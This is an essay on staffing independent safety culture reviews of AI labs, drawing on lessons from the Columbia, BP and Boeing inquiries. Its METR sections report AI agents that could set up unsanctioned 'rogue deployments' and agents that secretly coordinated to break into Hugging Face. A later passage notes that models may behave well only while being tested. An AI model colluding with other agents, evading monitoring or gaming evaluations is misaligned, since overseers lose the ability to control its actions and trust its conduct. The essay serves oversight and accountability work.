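# External safety culture review teams for AI labs: membership, qualifications and independence

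## What a safety culture review is, and who examines AI labs from outside today

A safety culture review is a structured assessment of how an organisation deals with danger in its everyday work. Reviewers examine whether staff notice hazards, whether they speak up about them, and whether anyone acts on them despite schedule and financial pressure. They interview staff, run surveys, sit in on meetings and read internal documents. The practice began in nuclear power and spread to other industries where accidents are rare but can be ruinous.

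AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, already let some outsiders look at their work. Non-profit organisations test the labs' models, grade their published policies and have begun to spend short periods on their premises. They look almost entirely at the technology or the paperwork, rather than at the habits of the people who build the models and decide when to release them. Because people use words like "audit" and "review" for all of these activities, it is easy to confuse one with another.

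### Safety culture and safety climate

The phrase "safety culture" came into general use after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. A group of senior experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their account of the accident, and later devoted a separate report to it, called INSAG-4 after the group's initials. INSAG-4 defines an organisation as having a safety culture when its characteristics and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety problems come first and get as much attention as their seriousness calls for.

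The definition covers both the organisation and the individual. INSAG-4 makes managers responsible for the framework, which consists of a policy, clear responsibilities, and enough people and money. Staff at every level then have to respond to it with a questioning attitude, careful work and a habit of sharing what they know. A company can have the framework without the response, so reading all the policies is perhaps half of a reviewer's job. The definition also requires attention in proportion to an issue's importance to safety, rather than a set amount of safety. If managers spend an hour on the wording of a press release and five minutes on a failed safety test, the company does badly by this standard, however many safety documents it has.

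Outside nuclear power, safety culture can be briefly defined as "the shared assumptions, values and habits that decide how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work". Insiders often can't see these clearly because they take them for granted.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually on a questionnaire. One mark of best practice in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, is an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Meeting this target would be useful evidence, but staff may feel no fear because managers politely welcome every concern and then do nothing, or because nobody has yet raised a concern that would have stopped a launch. The same staff with the same habits might also answer differently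 a week after a round of layoffs. Climate is only a partial indicator of culture, so a reviewer has to compare it with what people do.

### One late decision, seen four ways

Larkfield, an invented AI lab, plans to release a new model on a Thursday. On Tuesday evening a researcher discovers that the filter meant to block requests for help with dangerous pathogens sometimes fails when the model uses its new search tool. She has tried 40 prompts, and 11 got through. A proper test would take five days, and a competitor is rumoured to be launching on Friday. The release committee meets without her at nine on Wednesday evening and reaches her finding in the last ten minutes. By then her manager has summarised it as "some noise in the tool-use tests". The committee decides to release the model on time and tighten the filter the following week, and the safety lead signs the release form.

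A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators would ask Larkfield for the model with the search tool switched on, run thousands of prompts through it, and measure how often the filter fails and how much real help the answers contain. They might find that the 11 answers held nothing beyond what is in a school textbook, or that they were worse than the researcher feared, but either way they would learn nothing about Wednesday's meeting.

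A compliance audit checks whether a company follows a stated rule or its own published policy. Suppose Larkfield's policy requires the safety lead's signature before any release and a written plan for every known defect. Larkfield would pass the audit by producing both. The auditors would not check how late in the evening a committee heard bad news, or in whose words, because the policy has no rule about either.

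Incident investigators start work after something has gone wrong. If a user obtained working instructions through the search tool a month later, they would trace the harm back to its causes. They would ask which version of the filter was running, who knew about the 11 prompts and when, and how the finding was played down to "noise" as it was reported upward. This would lead them to the meeting, and investigators who trace the causes far enough end up writing about culture. But they examine only the one decision that turned out badly, and they wouldn't examine even that if nobody misused the tool.

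Safety culture reviewers would be interested in Wednesday's meeting even if the filter turned out to be fine, because they look for patterns. They would ask how many late findings Larkfield's staff reported in the past year, and how many of those moved a release date. They would also ask what the researcher thought would happen if she asked for five days, what happened to the last person who asked, and whether she, her manager and the committee's chair give the same account of the word "noise". Perhaps shipping with a known gap in a filter has become routine at Larkfield because no earlier gap led to harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. To find out whether the meeting was typical, the reviewers would talk to people separately, survey the rest of the staff, read the minutes and chat messages, and sit in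 on the next release meeting. They would accept a finding only when different kinds of evidence supported it, a rule researchers call triangulation.

A good result from one of these examinations is weak evidence about the others. Larkfield could have a harmless model and terrible habits, at least for a while. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a company correctly and then drawing a conclusion about the company's risk as a whole. Its examples are mostly technical, such as a well-guarded public product that sits alongside riskier internal models. Treating a clean model evaluation as a sign of a careful company would be the same error.

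### METR's work inside the labs

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own and what could go wrong, has had unusually deep access to several labs. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about the pace of progress and how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without any human knowing about it or allowing it. To do so, they would need a motive, the means and an opportunity. METR concluded that during that period the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the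 companies' countermeasures.

This comes close to a safety culture review in that METR assessed whole companies rather than single models. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The agents' "opportunity" also depends partly on how well people monitor them. But METR was investigating the agents, and did not set out to judge whether an engineer who noticed a strange log entry at midnight would wake anyone up.

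The terms of the pilot would also suit a culture review poorly. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These omissions may matter little in an estimate of what AI agents can do, but many of the findings in a culture review would be unflattering, and readers would want to compare companies.

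METR's second large piece of work in 2026 was an investigation of an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

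OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI intended them for release;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- how they collaborated;
- whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour (a question OpenAI added).

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was, and what it planned to fix. None of the seven questions concerns management or staff. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they asked about the agents' behaviour and how the datasets were created.

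According to METR's account, several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026. OpenAI says that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software repository that later served as the main message board. The test runs that led to the attack began in the second week of July. A culture reviewer would want to know who at OpenAI noticed any of this before July, what they took it to mean, whom they told, and whether it influenced the decision to launch tens of thousands more agents. Staff may have pieced the earlier episodes together only afterwards. METR's findings don't settle this, because it was outside the scope of the investigation.

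The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all of that in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time, and that another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose. A culture review team with access to a lab's internal messages would also be tempted to have a model read them. A model that sides with whoever wrote the text is badly suited to this work, which consists largely of comparing conflicting accounts of the same meeting.

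METR would like such investigations to become normal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the work or at least checking it. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives. An investigator with a broad mandate could also examine the people whose decisions helped shape the deployment conditions, but the proposal focuses on the model.

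The rest of METR's output has the same emphasis. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, ran to 5 November 2026 and included reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and tests of new models before release. It also included two exercises in which embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily inside a lab, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. No title on the list concerns safety culture.

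### What the public scorecards grade

Two organisations publish grades with the word "culture" in their names. Neither had the kind of access METR had, so they could base their grades only on what the companies and the press had already made public, plus some answers to a questionnaire.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators. One indicator, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with some confidence that the company will respond. The Institute lists several kinds of evidence for it: past whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disparagement agreements (contracts that bar former staff from criticising the company), signals from leaders, leaks, resignations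 over safety, and outside evidence of psychological safety (the shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment).

The company entries show how little of this is public. For Anthropic, the Institute recorded that the company had given up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, had supported a California law that protects whistleblowers, and had no publicly known retaliation cases since the previous summer's edition. For Google DeepMind, it listed legal claims by former Google employees, some of which the company disputes and one of which a judge dismissed. For Meta, it described an arbitration ruling that stops a former director from promoting a critical memoir. These are press reports and court cases, and no entry cites a staff survey of the kind the Institute names as best practice.

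Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) returned the Institute's questionnaire, and Z.ai skipped the part on whistleblowing. The questionnaire went to the companies, so even a full set of answers would be management's description of its own policies.

The Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its panel disagreed about how to interpret that. Some panellists thought there was not much to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. Both reactions are reasonable. A lab may have no reported incidents because staff settle problems internally or because nobody dares to object, and only someone who can talk to the staff can tell which.

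The panel's seven members then graded whole domains, with no fixed weights for the indicators inside them. Reporting culture therefore has no separate grade and counts towards "Governance & Accountability", where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The Institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

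A companion analysis of whistleblowing policies is more informative than the grade. The Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items drawn largely from international standards. All nine companies scored zero on regularly measuring whether their reporting system works, which includes tracking what became of reports, how many people suffered retaliation and whether those who reported were satisfied. A zero can mean that a company does this but didn't disclose it, but none of the nine had shown outsiders that it checks whether its system works.

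*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. These frameworks are published policies that explain how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. Three of the criteria concern culture: "tone from the top" (what leaders commit themselves to), risk culture (how far awareness of risk is part of daily work), and speak-up culture (whether staff can report problems safely).

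What earned points shows what the scores mean. On tone from the top, xAI received 50%, in part for the sentence in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". On risk culture the chip maker NVIDIA came first with 75%, for promises to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams and run safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. On speak-up culture Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both reached 90%, largely because their frameworks provide for anonymous reports. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

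All of these scores are based only on the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues excluded other company documents to make the comparison fair, and they could not see internal practice. They acknowledge that a company therefore scores too low if its practices are better than its document, and too high if it doesn't follow through on its commitments, and that outsiders cannot distinguish these cases without an independent audit. The scores also predate the policy that replaced Anthropic's framework in February 2026.

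The two scorecards rank xAI and OpenAI in opposite orders on speaking up. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture, because its framework commits to whistleblower protections, and gave OpenAI 25%. In the Future of Life Institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies, xAI averaged 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. The dates differ, but the main reason seems to be that the scorers read different documents. OpenAI keeps its rules for raising concerns in a separate policy, which SaferAI's method excludes. Neither pair of scores measures what happens to an employee who objects to a launch. Agreement between the two scorecards on safety frameworks would also provide little independent confirmation, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators in that domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied.

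None of this work by METR, the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI is a safety culture review. The Institute's panel consisted mostly of machine-learning professors and AI governance specialists, and their published biographies mention no organisational psychologist or expert in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and workload. A lab may still have commissioned a culture review and kept the results private, or another organisation may have published one.

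### Where culture appears in the AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed plan for better outside examination comes from Brundage and colleagues, 48 authors in all, most of them from universities, think tanks and AI testing organisations. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent auditors with deep access to private information check a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine three areas together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and governance, which includes safety culture.

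To tell readers how far they can trust a given audit, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that auditors take less on trust. At level 1 they accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2 they draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 should catch most concealment, and level 4 should hold up even against a well-resourced company that is determined to cheat, much as inspectors need when they verify an arms control treaty. The organisational side of each level looks like this:

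| Level | Length | How auditors examine the organisation | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Read the documents the company provides; interview key staff about governance and reporting lines | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records; interview staff across functions about practice as against policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
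| 3, high | Several years | Follow major decisions as they happen; interview anyone relevant; read internal messages about safety; carry out a cross-functional safety culture assessment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The authors very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judge that level 3, the first at which they list a culture assessment, appears "very difficult today" and that level 4 appears infeasible.

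At Larkfield, a level 1 auditor would learn that a release committee exists and who the safety lead reports to. A level 2 auditor would read the escalation log and talk to people on the safety and product teams, and might discover how 11 failed prompts came to be called "noise", if this release was in the sample. A level 3 auditor could have been present on Wednesday evening.

Culture can come up as early as level 1, when interviews begin. Brundage and colleagues note that "a culture of corner-cutting" may emerge in these interviews and point auditors towards gaps in the technical safeguards. Auditors assess culture in its own right only at level 3.

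A culture review may not have to wait that long. Much of the difficulty of level 3 is technical: it requires complete access to every model, automated monitoring over several years, and cryptographic records of how the company has used its computing power. A culture review instead needs interviews, observation, internal messages and minutes, all of which a willing lab could grant with existing technology. The paper's timetable also suggests that a review could start earlier, since it treats safety culture as one of the slow-moving parts of a company, suited to a deep assessment once or twice a year rather than continuous monitoring.

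There is still a case for placing culture review at Level 3. Level 3 auditors may examine any process or decision they choose, and someone other than the company must pay them. Without such conditions, a review team might meet only staff picked by managers, and might write its report with the next contract in mind. But these protections depend on contracts and funding, so a lab and its funders could arrange them for a standalone culture review years before anyone can account for every chip in a data centre.

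## Who sits on a review team

The most useful guides to staffing a standalone culture review at an AI lab are panels that examined other dangerous businesses. One studied NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, another reported on BP's US refineries in 2007, and a third reported on Boeing in 2024. All three included both engineers and people from other backgrounds, and this mix seems to have affected their findings. The effect is easiest to show for NASA, because one participant published a detailed account of how the panel produced its report.

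### The Columbia board

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, and its crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. NASA activated an investigation board straight away, following a plan it had drawn up after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board eventually had 13 members:

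| Member | Background | Route onto the board |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Gehman (chair) | Retired admiral; co-led the inquiry into the attack on the USS Cole | Chosen by the head of NASA |
| Stephen Turcotte | Commander, Naval Safety Center | NASA's plan |
| Kenneth Hess | Commander, Air Force Safety Center | NASA's plan |
| James Hallock | Head of aviation safety at a federal transport research centre | NASA's plan |
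| Steven Wallace | Head of accident investigation, Federal Aviation Administration | NASA's plan |
| John Barry | Director of plans and programmes, Air Force Materiel Command | NASA's plan |
| Duane Deal | Commander of an Air Force space wing | NASA's plan |
| Scott Hubbard | Director of a NASA research centre | NASA's plan |
| Roger Tetrault | Retired head of the company McDermott International | Added later |
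| Sheila Widnall | Professor of aeronautics; former Secretary of the Air Force | Added later |
| Sally Ride | Physicist and former astronaut; served on the Challenger commission | Added later |
| Douglas Osheroff | Physicist and Nobel laureate | Added later |
| John Logsdon | Director of a university institute for space policy | Added later |

Vaughan (2006), who worked for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, writes in *NASA Revisited* that seven of its members were chosen under NASA's plan because of the posts they held. She describes six of them as directors of safety, but by the board's own list only four ran a safety or accident investigation office. All seven worked for the government, as the board's chair, Harold Gehman, had for most of his life, and the press attacked the board for this.

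Congress objected too. Lytle's *NASA grants more independence to board investigating Columbia* describes a hearing at which one congressman said the inquiry "won't pass anybody's smell test of independence". The board needed NASA's approval for its policies, and its report was to go to NASA rather than straight to the public. Within hours of the hearing, Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, let the board set its policies and decide how to release its results. He also promised to appoint anyone Gehman asked for.

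Harold Gehman, who chaired the board investigating the Columbia accident, asked for several more members. The Los Angeles Times' *Team Investigating Columbia to Add 3 Members* (2003) reported that Ride, Osheroff and Logsdon would add expertise in physics and make the board somewhat more independent of NASA. Logsdon, who had never held a formal government post, said he could offer a historical perspective that the others lacked. Gehman had also made NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, take senior shuttle managers off the investigation, because he did not want people investigating themselves. According to SpaceDaily, NASA's head of safety had a non-voting seat at first. Gehman planned to give that seat to an astronaut instructor, who also worked for NASA.

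### What a sociologist added

Even the wider board had no professional scholar of organisations, except possibly Logsdon. The board got that expertise from Vaughan, who had written a book on the Challenger accident and coined "normalisation of deviance" to explain it. Gehman read the book two weeks after Columbia was lost and began recommending it to colleagues. Vaughan testified in April 2003, commented on drafts in May, and joined the staff in the summer.

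Vaughan's account shows how one discipline influenced the report. When she arrived, the outline ranked the organisational causes of the accident by importance. She doubted that readers would understand the ranking or what it meant for NASA. She proposed giving equal weight to NASA's history, its structure and culture, and its decisions, and showing how each influenced the next. Gehman agreed to the outline but thought that history was "a scene setter, not a cause". Vaughan answered that budget decisions years earlier had changed how the agency handled risk, and that each flight with damaged parts had made the next one easier to approve. She offered to write a trial chapter. Gehman accepted it, and thirteen readers then spent four hours going through it line by line. They shortened it and changed some of the wording, but by her account they kept all her points.

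The board's published statement of organisational causes listed schedule pressure, reliance on past success, and barriers to sharing safety information. Gehman told Congress that these factors were as much to blame as the foam. A board of engineers and generals might have reached some of these conclusions without Vaughan. But Hess's staff, who were drafting the chapter on organisational causes, had leaned towards explanations based on individual thinking and leadership, and told her that this came from their military background. Without her, the report might have focused more on the managers who refused the satellite pictures and less on why other managers would probably have refused them too.

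Vaughan is the main source on her own influence, but NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) confirms that she largely wrote the chapter. Her account also shows that other people contributed, including by collecting evidence that she interpreted. The chair had read her book, so her concepts were already in the drafts when she arrived. In April she had seen no evidence that pressure to launch had directly affected the decisions about Columbia. An investigator in the field later found such evidence, which changed her analysis.

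Vaughan's influence also depended on being present. In the chapter on NASA's safety system, she and Hess wanted to show how the agency's structure had led to the failure of its safety organisation. Barry, who had worked on the technical investigation, proposed an outline that covered the same topics without making that link. Hess and Vaughan were away in the last days before printing. Barry took over the writing, and the final chapter did not include the link. Vaughan still thought the chapter was skilful.

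One finding in *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, draws less on sociology. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. Four board members had run safety or accident investigation offices, which probably made them less likely to accept NASA's assurances without checking them.

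Other kinds of expertise were missing from the board or had too little influence on its report. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that Deal thought the report had buried or dropped tougher recommendations, on matters such as corroded parts and brittle bolts. The board also had less to offer on repairing a culture than on diagnosing one. At a dinner with NASA's leaders after the report came out, Vaughan found that they did not know how to carry out its advice on culture, which the board had left vague. She suggested placing sociologists and anthropologists around the agency and replacing them every year, before they got used to its ways. A member who had already turned round a bad safety culture might have given NASA more definite advice.

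### The Baker Panel

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on its safety culture. Reliable Plant reports that BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the panel, and the Board notes that BP funded it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) had 11 members and is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker.

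Baker was one of three politicians on the panel. Slade Gorton had been a senator and a member of the 9/11 Commission, and Sharon Priest had been Arkansas's Secretary of State. Their biographies mention no work on industrial safety. Presumably they gave the panel credibility with BP's directors, Congress and the refinery towns, where it held public meetings.

Four members had spent decades in the chemical and oil industries. Dennis Hendershot was a chemical engineer who specialised in preventing fires and explosions. Irv Rosenthal had managed safety at a chemical company and then sat on the Chemical Safety Board. Paul Tebo had run safety at DuPont, and Duane Wilson had been in charge of refining technology at ConocoPhillips. Another member, Glenn Erwin, monitored refinery safety across the country for the steelworkers' union and had once worked at a chemical plant in Texas City.

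The remaining three came from outside the industry:

- Frank "Skip" Bowman, a retired admiral, had been responsible for more than 100 nuclear reactors in the US Navy.
- Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how complex systems that depend on software can fail, and how to design them so that they don't.
- Douglas Wiegmann was a psychologist specialising in human factors, who had worked on aviation accidents and then moved to heart surgery.

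All three had also been involved in the response to the Columbia accident. Leveson and Wiegmann had consulted for the investigation, and Bowman had testified to Congress about the nuclear navy's safety culture. Within three years, the same few people had advised on both spacecraft and oil refineries. AI labs would draw on the same small pool of experts and compete for them with other industries that have accidents.

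The panel's best-known finding is that BP took a reduction in injuries from slips, falls and vehicle accidents as a sign that its refineries were safe. Explosions have different causes, so a refinery can have very few of these injuries and still be close to an explosion. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it treated a falling rate of offensive chatbot answers as evidence that it could control its autonomous agents.

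Members signed the findings jointly, so matching findings to people is partly guesswork. Hendershot, Rosenthal and Tebo had worked for years on the difference between the two kinds of accident, so they probably contributed to the point about injury rates. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also reported long overtime hours and an "initiative overload", in which head office launched so many well-meant programmes that refinery staff could not keep up. Either Wiegmann or Erwin would have looked for these problems. When the panel assessed trust between managers and workers, it expressly included the workers' representatives, which suggests Erwin's influence.

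Trust varied widely between BP's five refineries. The panel found a very open atmosphere at Cherry Point, a generally good one at Carson, and a lack of trust at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. Yet it found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five. A team that had visited only Cherry Point, or had listened only to what people said about their managers, would have been far too optimistic about BP.

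To supplement its members' experience, the panel hired technical consultants to inspect the refineries, surveyed the workforce, interviewed staff and managers, and met other companies to compare their practices. This division of labour would suit an AI lab, since ten people can judge the evidence about a large company only if others help collect it.

The panel also recommended that BP appoint an independent monitor to report to its board every year for five years on how far the company had carried out the panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's US Refineries*. BP said it would adopt the recommendations and appointed Wilson as the monitor. He already knew the findings and the refineries, so he could start quickly. But as a retired refining executive, he was better placed to judge whether BP had caught up with its equipment inspections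 than whether operators in Toledo now trusted their managers. He would also be checking progress against a report he had signed, which would make its mistakes harder for him to notice. A lab could appoint two monitors, one of them a culture specialist who had not been on the original team.

### The Boeing panel

In 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to convene a panel to review Boeing. The law specified which kinds of expert to include. The FAA named 24 people from NASA, its own staff, airlines, engine makers, unions, and Boeing's rival Airbus. One member, Javier de Luis, was an aerospace engineer at MIT whose sister had died in the second crash.

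In its 2024 report, the panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Staff doubted that the company's reporting channels were open and free of retaliation. Boeing also employs engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, and the panel found that managers could still punish them through pay and through the rankings that decide who loses their job first. The panel included union members, and people who negotiate over pay and rankings are likely to notice that risk. The panel also criticised Boeing for paying too little attention to human factors and for giving pilots too little say in design. An airline or a pilots' union would know what it is like to receive an aircraft designed without consulting its pilots. As with BP, these links between the panel's membership and its findings are plausible rather than proven.

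The regulator, not Boeing, chose this panel and gave itself seats, although it had been criticised over the same crashes. Airbus was also represented, which would be awkward to copy in AI. A competitor's engineer understands the work better than almost anyone, but a lab would be reluctant to show its release decisions to a rival. People who have left a rival lab are the nearest substitute.

### Evidence from factory audits

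Three panels are too few to show which kinds of member make a difference, but more routine inspections provide a larger sample. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Companies that buy from such factories use private auditors to check working conditions against a code of conduct, and the study tested which features of the audit team were associated with more or fewer recorded violations.

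Audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had less training or experience, and when all their members were men. They also recorded fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, or when the factory was paying for the audit. So in this setting the results depended partly on who did the inspecting, even though every auditor was supposed to apply a standard.

The study is correlational. Nobody assigned audit teams to factories at random, so some teams may have gone to better factories. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. The data also included only the violations that auditors recorded, with no independent count of actual violations. Fewer recorded violations on a return visit could mean that the auditor had grown lenient, or that the factory had fixed the problems recorded on the first visit.

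Applying these results to AI labs is another large extrapolation. A factory auditor looks for things like a locked fire exit or a missing wage record, and finding more of them is usually better. A culture reviewer has no such list, and a report with 60 findings may be worse than one with six. There are also too few frontier labs to repeat the analysis on them. The gender result may also depend on the setting. In factories where many workers are women, they may talk more freely to a female auditor, but this matters less when the person holding back is a male engineer worried about his shares.

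The findings on experience and repeat visits are easier to apply to AI labs, because the likely reasons for them hold for any inspector. Inexperienced inspectors may not know where to look, and those who return to the same site may stop noticing problems there. If a lab commissions a second review two years after the first, replacing about half the team would keep some people who know the lab and add others who are new to it. I would not use the study to support more than that.

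### Outsiders from nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches, left the company in 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his complaint that OpenAI releases systems, waits for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, which he thinks is too risky for models as capable as the current ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

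Robinson wants labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough backups that the mistake doesn't bring down the plane, and he thinks AI does not have them yet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, he called on AI companies to bring in safety experts from industries that already manage such risks. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence don't find humility easy.

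Robinson was talking about how labs should operate, but his argument also supports putting these experts on a review team, because they have seen another way of working. If a committee heard about a failed safety test in the last ten minutes of an evening meeting, a former airline safety manager would probably ask why the meeting went ahead, while someone who has spent a career at AI labs may think this is normal.

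Reviewers from power stations may not understand what they see at an AI lab. A power station runs a known design by written procedures, so a departure from procedure is a warning sign. Researchers at an AI lab try new things, often without a procedure, and a reviewer might mistake ordinary research for recklessness. Mistaking weak safeguards for strong ones is more dangerous. A lab could show the reviewer three monitoring systems, and the reviewer might count three layers of protection without realising that all three rely on similar models and can be fooled by the same trick. AI models, unlike power station equipment, may also behave differently during an inspection. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported Robinson's warning that models may recognise an alignment test and behave well only for its duration.

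Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks some of it. Earlier panels also combined people from different fields. When Wiegmann and Leveson reviewed BP's refineries, he had worked on aviation and surgery and she had worked on aerospace, but they served alongside people who had spent their careers in chemical plants. Outsiders to an industry seem most useful when someone else on the review team can tell them whether an explanation makes sense. If only the lab's employees can do that, the lab is in effect reviewing itself.

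### Ten seats for a lab of 4,000 people

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented lab that released a model with a leaky filter, has 4,000 staff and agrees to a review. A team of ten could look like this:

| Seat | Question it answers | What the team would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair who has led a contested public inquiry outside AI | Which findings matter most, and do they survive Larkfield's objections? | An overall conclusion; each specialist might write a good chapter and stop there |
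| Organisational sociologist | How did 11 failures in 40 prompts turn into "some noise"? | The route that bad news takes; the manager who wrote the phrase would get all the blame |
| Organisational psychologist | What did the researcher think would happen if she asked for five more days? | The concerns that staff never raised |
| Human factors specialist | Could tired people have judged her finding properly in ten minutes? | Overwork, confusing forms and badly timed meetings |
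| System-safety engineer | If the filter fails, what else prevents harm? | Safeguards that look separate but fail together |
| AI researcher with recent experience of training or testing large models | Was the finding serious, and would five days have settled it? | Technical excuses that sound good, and alarms that are false |
| Release or on-call engineer from another lab | What do people skip in order to ship on Thursday? | Shortcuts that appear in no policy or organisation chart |
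| Former nuclear or airline manager who has repaired a poor safety culture | What would a well-run plant have done, and how could Larkfield get there? | Alternatives to the industry's habits, and advice that managers can follow |
| Staff representative | Who hasn't talked to the team, and why? | Contractors, recent leavers and people whose visas depend on their jobs |
| Critic of the industry | Why did a rival's launch on Friday count as a reason to hurry? | Assumptions that everyone else in the room shares |

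A release engineer is worth including alongside the AI researcher. The researcher can judge whether a test was sound, and the engineer knows from being on call how people get round a safety check that is blocking a launch. Erwin had similar knowledge of refineries.

The staff seat is harder to fill than it was at BP, because Larkfield has no union to nominate anyone. Its managers shouldn't choose, since they would probably pick someone they get on with. Staff could elect a former colleague by secret ballot. A current employee would know more about recent events, but would have to go back to work for the people the report discusses.

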